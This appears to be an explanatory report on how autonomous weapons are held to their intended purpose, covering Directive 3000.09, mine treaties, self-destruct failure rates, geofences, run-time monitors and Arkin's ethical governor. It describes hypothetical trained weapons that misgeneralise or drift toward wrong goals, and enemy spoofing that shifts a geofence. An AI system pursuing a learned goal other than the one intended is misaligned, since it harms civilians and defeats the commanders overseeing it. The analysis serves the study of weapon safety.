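# Keeping an autonomous weapon within its intended purpose: anchoring mechanisms and their limits in contested environments

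## What a weapon's intended purpose is and how its actions can depart from it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it. Its intended purpose is to attack the targets that person has in mind, in a certain place and for a certain time, for some military end. The weapon makes its final choices minutes or hours later, from sensor readings that people may be unable to check.

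Militaries, engineers and lawyers have proposed many ways of keeping those choices within the intended purpose, including map boundaries, software checks, radio links that can carry a stop command, and treaty rules. No established term covers them all. Here, *anchoring mechanism* means any design feature, rule or procedure for keeping a weapon within its intended purpose after activation. Their effectiveness depends largely on whether they keep working despite enemy jamming and deception, and on whether a weapon that learned its behaviour from data keeps the goals its makers wanted.

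### Where the line for autonomy falls

The definition of an autonomous weapon comes, with small changes, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds only the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), but its definitions have spread into mainstream debate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

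The department contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of target, such as a model of tank, is not. Weapons that a human supervises and can override still count as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without the supervisor doing anything.

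It therefore matters who selects the target, and the hardware alone does not determine that. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, so users reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The reverse may have happened in Libya. The Turkish manufacturer STM says a human operator carries out the strikes by its Kargu-2 drone, but forces there used it against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously, which STM disputes. More recently, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack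 targets without an operator.

### The parts of a purpose

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. A commander might send one to destroy mobile air-defence radars inside a 10 km by 10 km box within 30 minutes. The commander wants the radars gone because friendly aircraft must cross the box at the end of that time. A radio link connects the munition to an operator, but the link may fail.

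A similar weapon, the Israeli Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The munition in the example is autonomous for the same reason: "mobile air-defence radars" is a class of target, and the munition itself selects which radars to attack. If the operator had selected three particular radars on a screen before launch, the same munition would be semi-autonomous.

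The commander's purpose has several parts, and they differ in how far anyone can put them into a machine.

| Part of the purpose | In the example | What the weapon can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Mobile air-defence radars | A target profile: the set of sensor readings that it treats as a match |
| Area | The 10 by 10 km box | A geofence: a boundary in coordinates that it must not cross or fire beyond |
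| Duration | 30 minutes | A clock |
| Conditions | The radar is transmitting; no civilians are close by | Sensor checks, the first easy and the second hard |
| Desired end | Friendly aircraft cross the box safely | Nothing that a sensor reads directly |
| Rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may use force) | No strike within 500 metres of a hospital | Coordinates for known hospitals; judgement for the rest |
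| Law of war | No attack on civilians, and none with excessive expected civilian harm | Little, beyond what people worked out before launch |

A clock and a position fix are enough to check the time and area limits. The desired end is the reason for those limits, and it is the hardest part of the purpose to measure. Suppose the radars drive out of the box after five minutes and keep going. The air corridor is then open, and a munition that keeps searching for another 25 minutes stays within its limits but adds only risk. Or suppose a radar stops 200 metres beyond the boundary, from where it still threatens the aircraft. The commander might want it destroyed, or might have drawn the boundary there because friendly troops hold the next valley, and the coordinates would be the same either way.

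A departure from purpose is any action outside the intended purpose, whatever its cause. It can occur even when the weapon hits the right class of target. For example, if the munition destroys a genuine enemy radar in minute 40, with friendly aircraft already overhead, it has acted outside what the commander authorised.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known principle is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. A more concrete clause in the same paragraph requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant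 constraints that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do this must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

Suppose the munition in the example has a radar in view at minute 29 and needs two minutes to reach it. The clause requires it to break off or get an operator's approval to continue. If the link is dead, breaking off is the only fallback behaviour the clause allows, where fallback behaviour means what a system does when it loses its link, its position or its confidence. The clause applies only when the munition cannot stay within its constraints, so a munition that loses contact with its operator at minute 10 but still has a good clock and a good position may keep attacking radars. A commander who wants loss of contact to end the mission has to make continued contact one of the constraints.

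The Department of Defense asks for testing, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" in this behaviour, which is less than a guarantee. The behaviour must match what commanders and operators intend, but the directive's glossary does not define commander's intent, and the directive prescribes no method for encoding intentions in a machine. The requirement to terminate works only if the system can detect that it cannot comply, and a munition with a false position fix may detect no problem. The department places the duty to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

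Before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, three senior officials must verify that the design satisfies the clause on time, area and intentions, and that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets. The exemptions mainly cover human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel, so the radar-hunting munition would need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the clause still applies.

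The glossary defines a *failure* as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". It defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent allow. The two can overlap, but a munition whose motor dies over an empty field has failed without engaging anything. If a munition works exactly as its engineers designed it but destroys something its commander never meant to hit, it is hard to say whether a failure has occurred, because the munition performed as designed but not as intended.

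The department adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Every anchoring mechanism therefore involves a trade-off. A stricter target profile spares more bystanders but also misses more radars, any of which may then be used to shoot down an aircraft. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Instead, the department assigns its research chief to oversee research priorities, including work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

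### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

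The memorandum does not mention the clause on time, area and intentions, and its general policy could support a revision that either loosens or tightens it. The White House wants faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also wants AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the update to respect the chain of command. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The 2023 directive has no separate term for steerability.

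In a letter of 12 June, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made public, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, listed geographic limits and the ability to terminate among the directive's existing safeguards. He warned that weakening them could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that a foreign adversary might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Gallego had no draft of the revision to criticise, so his warning concerns what it might do.

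The 90 days ran out on about 3 September 2026. By early October, no revised text, or report that the department had issued one, appears to have become public. The 2023 wording therefore remains the latest public version, and it is unknown whether the clause has changed. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of a related document, its targeting doctrine, without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

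### Six routes to a departure

Policy of this kind defines the harm by its result, but preventing the harm also requires knowing its causes. There are at least six for the radar-hunting munition. The illustrations are hypothetical and each isolates one cause, though a real incident may well combine several.

People can specify the goal badly. Suppose the unit that prepares the munition sets its target profile to any ground transmitter in a certain frequency band, and a civilian weather radar in its assigned area transmits in that band. The munition detects the radar, correctly matches it to the profile and destroys it. Every component has worked, but the profile covered more than the commander intended.

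In cases of mistaken perception, the instruction is sound but the weapon misapplies it. Suppose the target profile correctly describes the outline of a military radar vehicle, but smoke hides half of a lorry carrying a drilling mast, and the munition's image-recognition software labels the lorry a radar.

Circumstances can also change after an order is given. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the original search area, because nobody assessed those tanks individually. Mobile radars raise the same difficulty. At 40 km/h, a radar vehicle crosses the whole search box in 15 minutes. If friendly troops capture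 the vehicle after launch while the link is down, the munition may dive on it while they are standing on it.

A trained system may acquire a goal that differs from the intended one. Developers who train a weapon instead of programming each step reward it for results in simulation, such as destroying radars. Training then produces an internal goal that earns this reward. If every simulated radar stood among missile launchers and generator lorries, "destroy the radar" and "destroy the largest cluster of warm vehicles" would earn the same reward. If the largest cluster in actual use were a civilian convoy, a weapon that had learned the second goal would attack it. A better camera would not prevent this, because the system can already distinguish lorries from radars. A difference between training conditions and conditions of use is a distribution shift, and researchers call competent pursuit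 of the wrong goal under such a shift goal misgeneralisation.

The goal may also be right at launch and change during operation, which is called goal drift. For example, munitions launched one after another over an afternoon might share data and update their software after every confirmed hit. Because generator lorries are easier to hit than radars, the software could assign more value to lorries with each update, until the twentieth munition passes over a radar to reach a lorry. A weapon whose software doesn't change after launch cannot drift in this way.

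Lastly, in a contested environment the enemy actively disrupts communications, navigation, sensing or software. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Suppose the enemy spoofs the satellite navigation signal so that the munition computes a position 3 km west of its true one. The geofence is defined by coordinates, so the area it covers on the ground shifts 3 km east. The munition attacks an allied radar of the same type 2 km beyond the eastern edge of the box, and logs the strike as 1 km inside it.

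Only two of these six causes concern the machine's goals. It may have learned a goal that differs from the intended one, or its goal may change during operation. The other four arise from the instruction, the sensing, the age of the order or the enemy's action. A badly specified goal is also a wrong goal, but people wrote it down, so someone else can read the profile before launch and notice that it includes weather radars. A goal that emerged from training is not written down, so developers have to infer it from the machine's behaviour.

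The distinction makes no difference to people on the ground. In all six cases the weapon hits something the commander did not mean to hit, and the Department of Defense would class the result as an unintended engagement whatever the cause. Its list of causes of failure includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyber-attack, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, but not learned or changing goals. The omission leaves no legal gap, because the list is open-ended and "inability to perform as intended" is broad enough to cover such goals. It suggests, though, that the drafters were thinking more about breakdown, surprise and enemy action than about a system that works well but towards the wrong goal.

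How to prevent another incident depends on what caused the first. Better sensors address mistaken perception but do not help if the weapon acted on an outdated order. Retraining might correct a wrongly learned goal but would not help if the enemy had spoofed the weapon's position fix. The evidence after a strike may not show which of these occurred. A loitering munition destroys itself on impact, and a burnt-out convoy looks the same whether the software mistook lorries for radars or was targeting lorries.

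### Competing views on what should hold the weapon to its task

People disagree about where to put the safeguard because the causes are so varied and hard to tell apart. One view is that commanders should limit the targets, area and duration before launch so tightly that little can go wrong. Another relies on run-time monitors, software that checks each proposed action during the mission and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. Critics of fixed rules argue that no list can anticipate everything that happens on a battlefield. They would give the machine a usable version of commander's intent, the short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state that guides human subordinates when their orders no longer fit. Supporters of human control want a person to be able to stop the munition at any point in its half-hour mission, but this depends entirely on a communications link that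 may fail. Others think nothing can reliably hold a weapon to its purpose if people cannot predict its behaviour, and they would prohibit such weapons.

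## Limits set before launch on targets, area and time

A commander can restrict a weapon before launch by choosing a place, a period and a class of target in which even a crude device can do little outside its task. Supporters of this approach can point to more than a century of practice, mostly with devices far simpler than the radar-hunting munition. Their best argument is that a restriction limits the harm whatever causes the weapon to depart from its task. A munition that runs out of fuel after 30 minutes over an empty plain can do only limited damage, however bad its target profile, camera or training. People can also check the restriction beforehand with a map, a clock and a fuel gauge, and it needs no radio link.

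### Sea mines and torpedoes in 1907

An automatic contact mine explodes when any ship's hull strikes it. The states that drew up Hague Convention VIII in 1907 conceded in its preamble that they could not forbid such mines, so they limited how long the mines could stay dangerous. Article 1 bans drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also bans anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed.

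In each case, the weapon must become harmless at about the point where it stops serving its user's purpose. A torpedo that has missed no longer has a target, and a mine that has broken loose has left the area its user chose. The one-hour limit on drifting mines also restricts the area they can threaten. In a 2-knot current, a mine travels less than 4 km before it must be harmless.

The rules for mines that stay on their moorings are much weaker. Article 3 obliges the warring states to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, but doesn't specify how long. States that did not yet own mines of the required pattern promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", also without a deadline. The convention applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty and its history, the convention has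 never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The study still concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines. The treaty shows what its drafters thought a simple mechanism could do, but offers little evidence of how well such mechanisms worked.

### Numerical limits for land mines

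The Amended Mines Protocol, in full *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and covers mines on land. Its technical annex sets time limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs out for good. Together, the two features must leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

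If 10% of the mines survive the first mechanism, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of those survivors to keep the combined failure rate within 0.001 (0.10 × 0.01). A battery that runs down is a good back-up because it disables the mine without anything having to trigger it.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines can meet the same standard or be confined to a marked area. Under Article 5, forces may use long-lived mines if they fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before they leave. The protocol lifts these duties if enemy action forces them out of the area or makes compliance impossible. Fencing therefore protects civilians only while someone can maintain it, unlike a battery, which runs down regardless of who holds the area.

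### How self-destruct devices performed

The 1991 Gulf War was the largest American test of self-destructing land mines in combat. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that American forces had used about 118,000 of them. Most models could be set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.99%, based on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines. At that rate about 12 of the 118,000 should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977 failures.

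If both totals are right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed, more than 160 times the claimed rate. The Army's field manual gave a failure rate of 2 to 5%. But a serious flaw in the contractor's count is that it includes 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although the services reported firing only 432 in the whole war. Pentagon experts suggested to GAO that the mines might have malfunctioned or been misused, that failure rates might be higher than reported, or that forces might have used many thousands more mines than the records showed. The Department of Defense also objected that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with land mines and so implied too high a failure rate. However, the Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its recording thorough and accurate. An Army study in July 2000 put the RAAM dud rate above 7% with one fuze setting and above 10% with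 another.

Most of these figures would still satisfy the protocol's 10% limit on self-destruct failures. The stricter limit of one in a thousand applies to mines that still work, and a dud may be inert. When the Army tested a system called Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one of those was a dud that could still explode, and 24 had never armed. Nobody knows how many of the 1,977 duds in Kuwait would have gone off under a foot or a tank track. The clearance teams treated them all as hazardous, and some members thought they had seen such mines explode by themselves more than a year after the war. The evidence from Kuwait makes the 99.99% claim hard to believe, but self-destruction could still have removed the great majority of the mines.

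A later case shows that a back-up can fail along with the device it backs up. The M85 is a bomblet, one of the small charges that a cluster munition scatters, and it has a self-destruct fuze in case the impact fuze fails. Manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1% failed. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, surveyed places in southern Lebanon that Israel had struck in 2006 and estimated a failure rate of around 10%. At the three sites with the best data it was 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Ejection forces, excessive spin or collisions had damaged many of the duds before they finished arming, disabling both fuzes.

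Two mechanisms that each fail 10% of the time leave 1% of bomblets unexploded if their failures are independent, but as many as 10% if a single knock breaks both. Testing had not revealed this problem, partly because testers fired onto hard ground. The impact fuze works well there, so the self-destruct fuze was rarely needed, as King and colleagues point out. A loitering munition has the same weakness if its self-destruct timer runs on the computer that steers it, because one software crash can disable both the steering and the timer.

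### How the limits work on a modern weapon

Military practice with autonomous weapons has followed the same pattern as the law on mines. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) describes two restrictions on American designs. Engineers load the weapon with a library of approved target types, and it attacks only what matches. Its users also limit the size of the area it searches and how long it searches. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, favours keeping autonomous weapons available, so he has no motive to exaggerate the need for such limits. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found the same arrangement in loitering weapons worldwide.

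The first limit is the target profile, which can be very simple. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact. According to Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, their profile consists of features such as speed and angle of approach, for which operators set minimum and maximum values. These values don't identify an object as hostile, so the guns will also destroy a friendly object that matches. Crews can tolerate such a crude test because few friendly objects fly straight at a ship at missile speed, and because the crew uses the gun as a last resort and can switch it off.

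The Harpy uses a different kind of target profile, based on radar transmissions. Few civilian vehicles emit these, so the profile excludes buses and lorries far more reliably than a comparison of shapes would, but it also excludes an enemy radar whose crew has switched it off.

A second limit restricts where the weapon searches. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, can attack targets beyond the launching aircraft's line of sight. In this mode it searches a pre-programmed "kill box", according to CSIS. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) shows that the settings for this search include the target's estimated position and the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself.

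Suppose friendly troops occupy the first 6 km of the missile's path and the enemy tanks are about 9 km away. The crew sets the search to start at 7.5 km and stop at 10.5 km. The seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, does not look for targets before 7.5 km, so the missile will not attack vehicles in that stretch even if they resemble enemy tanks. The trade publication Army Technology describes this delayed start as a way of limiting collateral damage. Once the search begins, the radar sweeps the ground ahead and to each side. If it covers a strip 1 km wide, the missile's acquisition basket, the area in which the seeker can find and lock on to a target, is 3 square km. If the missile finds no match there, it flies on to the self-destruct distance and destroys itself.

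Restricting a missile to a chosen area does not improve its ability to recognise targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the operator still has to assess the danger to civilians and friendly forces inside that area. The Brimstone missile can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings, but target recognition in general gets rapidly worse in bad weather and cluttered surroundings.

A missile on a nearly straight path passes over its search area once. A loitering munition turns and circles, so it also needs a geofence to keep it from following a moving vehicle out of the authorised area. The geofence works only if the munition's position fix is accurate, which an enemy may try to prevent, and only if its software starts turning it back early enough for its speed.

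A shorter time limit reduces the area that a weapon has to search for a moving target. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch, according to Work. After half an hour, a ship that can make 30 knots could be anywhere within 28 km of its position at launch, so the missile has to search about 2,400 square km. After a quarter of an hour, the area is about 600 square km, a quarter of the size.

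When its time limit expires, a loitering munition might fly back, dive into ground that planners have chosen because it is empty, or blow itself up in the air. The last option scatters debris on whatever lies below, so planners have to choose a place for it too.

### Counting the expected mistakes

A simple calculation shows how much these limits can achieve. Take the radar-hunting munition and its box of 10 km by 10 km. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon or place. Suppose the box contains two non-target vehicles per square km, and the munition has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a radar. The expected number of mistaken matches is the area multiplied by the density of vehicles and by the chance of error:

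100 × 2 × 0.005 = 1

To avoid any mistaken matches, the munition must judge every vehicle correctly. The probability of that is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 63%, even with an error rate of only 0.5% per vehicle, because the munition judges 200 vehicles.

| Search area | Non-target vehicles | Expected mistaken matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
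| 100 square km | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 50 square km | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 25 square km | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 3 square km | 6 | 0.03 | 3% |

Halving the area halves the expected number of mistakes, although the chance of at least one falls by less than half. The last row uses the 3 square km basket from the missile example. The recognition software has the same error rate in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from having fewer vehicles to classify.

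A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so not every false match leads to a mistaken strike. Suppose the box also holds one genuine radar, which the munition always recognises, and the munition comes across the vehicles in random order. The chance that it meets a false match before the radar, and so destroys the wrong vehicle, is about 37% for the full box. If the commander halves the box and the radar is still inside, the chance drops to about 21%.

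The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster. If one common model of lorry looks like a radar vehicle, the munition will tend to misidentify every lorry of that model. The long-run average may still be one mistake per mission, but many missions would have none and a few would have several. Ten missions without a mistake would then give a commander less reason for confidence than if errors were independent.

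Time matters because traffic brings new vehicles into the box. If every vehicle there leaves during the 30 minutes and another replaces it, the munition may assess 400 vehicles. The expected number of mistaken matches then doubles to two, and the chance of at least one rises to 87%.

A time limit also restricts how much older the commander's information can get after launch. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films the box just before launch and the footage shows no civilians. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, so one that enters the box during a 30-minute mission must have started within 20 km of it. To rule out new arrivals, planners would have to check the box and a 20 km margin around it, about 2,200 square km in all. A five-minute limit would reduce that area to about 270 square km. However, the munition's clock measures time only from launch, and the footage may already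 be old by then. If the drone filmed the box 20 minutes before launch, the commander's information will be 50 minutes old when the 30-minute limit expires.

### Choosing a place with nobody else in it

The density of non-targets affects the risk of an unintended engagement as much as the size of the area does. Where there are almost none, even a weapon that identifies targets poorly can search a wide area for a long time with little risk. The US Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a deep-water mine that could wait on the seabed and release a torpedo without human approval when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them, and the mine did not attack surface ships. Only the last of these protections depended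 on the mine's ability to identify targets.

Few places on land are reliably empty of civilians. South Korean and Israeli companies have built sentry guns that detect people by heat and movement, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that these guns cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Some lawyers conclude that using them without a human decision would always be unlawful. Others would allow it where no civilians can reasonably be expected and the use of force would be proportionate, such as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Nobody has tried this there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. The maker of the South Korean Super aEgis II designed it to fire without human approval, but even for sites such as air bases and border strips, prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, all its users now require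 an operator to unlock the gun and give the order to fire.

### Whether narrow limits defeat the point of autonomy

Commanders send a weapon to search when they do not know exactly where the target is. If a mobile radar is equally likely to be anywhere in a 100 square km search area, halving the area halves the chance that the weapon will find it. In a fast-moving war, the enemy may have left a small search area by the time the weapon arrives, so a commander who sets limits tight enough to feel safe may end up with a weapon that rarely hits a target.

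The American LOCAAS was a small munition for hunting missile launchers that fire and then drive off to hide. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square km). It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Work regards the decision as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon that it considers too risky. A critic could equally call it a failure of pre-set limits, because the weapon needed a large search area to be useful against mobile launchers and nobody was willing to approve one.

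Time limits attract a similar complaint. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, opposes bans and what he calls excessive restrictions on autonomous weapons. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that uncrewed aircraft misidentify fewer targets when they can loiter for a long time, because they can observe a target for as long as it takes to be sure. This is true of a system that uses the extra time to look again at the same vehicle, but not of a munition that uses it to examine new ones, as the traffic calculation shows. A sensible time limit would therefore distinguish between time for searching and time for confirming a target the weapon has already found.

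Supporters of tight limits can reply that loose ones also hamper a mobile army, which cannot safely cross ground where it has used weapons without recording their area. GAO found that some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines on ground that their own side might have to cross. Human Rights Watch, citing declassified Army documents, reports that American troops broke through the Iraqi defences so quickly that they entered their own minefields while the mines were still live. An officer who travelled beyond Kuwait City after the fighting found American minefields without markings or maps.

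The commander can also replace one large box with a series of small ones, such as four of 25 square km instead of one of 100. Before each launch, someone can then look at new reconnaissance, skip a box that contains a market town and move the next one to where the radar was last transmitting. Without these extra decisions, four munitions that each search one small box have the same expected number of mistakes as one that searches the whole area. Searching in stages requires more munitions, more reconnaissance and a launcher close enough for short flights.

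Engineers could also improve recognition. If they cut the chance of error from 0.5% to 0.05%, the munition can search ten times the area with the same expected number of mistakes. Work expects AI to bring such improvements, and he notes that misidentification, mostly by people, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. But the new error rate is hard to know. A commander can measure a box on a map but has to take the 0.05% from tests, and test results for self-destructing mines and M85 bomblets were far too optimistic.

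These replies do not resolve situations in which the target moves fast, traffic is heavy and the reconnaissance is out of date. Tight limits then imply that the commander should not launch the munition. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the commander does instead. Cancelling the attack spares the civilians in the area but may lead to the loss of the aircraft that the radar threatens. Shelling the same area with unguided artillery could easily kill more people than the munition would have.

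### Why a valid box can contain a pointless attack

Limits on targets, area and time leave out the reason for using force. Article 6 of the Amended Mines Protocol was an attempt to include it for one group of weapons, mainly anti-vehicle mines that forces scatter from a distance. As far as feasible, these mines should have a back-up feature that stops them working when they no longer serve "the military purpose" for which they were placed. Engineers cannot build a mine that detects this, so they can only fit a timer or a battery with a certain life, and the person who sets it has to guess how long the purpose will last.

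In 1991, the guess behind such limits was wrong wherever American troops reached their own minefields while the mines were still live. If one of those mines had exploded under an American vehicle, it would have been within its set area and time and responding to the kind of object that triggers it. But the mines were there to obstruct the Iraqi army, and the American advance had ended the need for that before their timers ran out.

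The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines has the same problem. Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast if the "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping. An officer who lays a mine to stop warships may therefore act lawfully, while one who lays an identical mine in the same water only to stop merchant ships does not. The difference lies only in the officers' orders and intentions, since either mine can sink both kinds of ship.

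The radar-hunting munition has a better sensor than a contact mine but the same limitation. Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire 15 minutes after launch, and the friendly aircraft turn back. The link is down, so the munition keeps searching. Twenty minutes after launch, it finds and destroys a genuine enemy radar, well inside the permitted area and with 10 minutes left before its time limit. The attack breaks the ceasefire and protects nobody, since no aircraft are coming. A 15-minute limit would have prevented the attack, but without a ceasefire, the same limit would have left a working radar in the aircraft's path.

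## Rules that software enforces during the mission

A component on board the weapon has to compare each planned movement and attack with the limits, such as a boundary on a map, and stop any that would break them. A simple mechanism can do this in a naval mine, while in a loitering munition a run-time monitor does it. One view is that a good monitor can make even an untrusted weapon safe.

The software that plans the flight and chooses the targets may include a neural network that nobody can test in every situation it might encounter. Engineers can place a much smaller program between this planner and the controls to pass on only the commands that satisfy fixed rules. They then have to verify the small program instead of the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that this verification does not become harder as the planner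 grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change the planner.

The monitor can block a bad action whether it comes from a coding error, a wrongly learned goal or goal drift, because the planner always has to send a command first. Limits set before launch also apply regardless of the cause.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied this idea to lethal force in the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He called his component an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within its working limits. It sits between a robot's control software and its weapons and holds a list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and a logical formula specifies when it applies. Constraints from the law of war stay on the list from one mission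 to the next, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement go on the list for a particular mission.

Suppose the radar-hunting munition carries a governor, and its control software proposes to dive on a vehicle. The governor first checks that the certainty of the sensor data about the target exceeds a threshold that people set before launch. It then blocks the attack if any prohibition is true, such as "the target is outside the box" or "the target is within 500 metres of a listed hospital". At least one obligation, such as "destroy air-defence radars that are transmitting", must also apply. Finally, the governor estimates the damage to people and buildings nearby. On a robot with several weapons, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the target's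 importance.

The obligation makes the design much stricter than a list of prohibitions, which would let the munition attack anything the drafters forgot to protect. Under Arkin's rule, an unforeseen situation normally leads to no attack, because no order requires one.

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group used basic predicate logic and that it did not have to be deep "because it is so explicit in many cases". Simple logic does not ensure that the robot can establish the facts that go into the formulas.

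### Switching to a trusted controller

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot does not fire. But if an aircraft is heading for a hillside, blocking the pilot's command leaves it on the same course. The Simplex architecture therefore pairs the complex controller with a simple backup that engineers trust, and a monitor switches between them.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Engineers therefore use a smaller set of states, called the safe set, from which the backup can keep to the rule indefinitely. At each step, the monitor predicts where the planner's next command would take the vehicle. The command goes through if the predicted state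 is in the safe set, and otherwise the backup takes over. Every command that goes through leaves the vehicle in a state from which the backup still works, so the rule should hold at every later step.

Some systems use a safe set that engineers computed before the mission. Others simulate the backup manoeuvre on board at each step. This suits complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but it makes the result sensitive to errors in the simulation.

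A winged munition cannot stop as a car can, so its backup might be to circle over ground that planners have checked until its fuel runs low. In an attack dive, the munition can no longer pull out below a certain height, and the monitor then has nothing safe to switch to. The monitor must therefore finish checking the target before the munition reaches that height, and it cannot safely call off the attack if a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the radar a second later.

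### Shields computed from a rule and a model

Simplex requires somebody to design a backup manoeuvre. Researchers have automated more of this work in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with rewards for good results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a "shield" from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or next happen.

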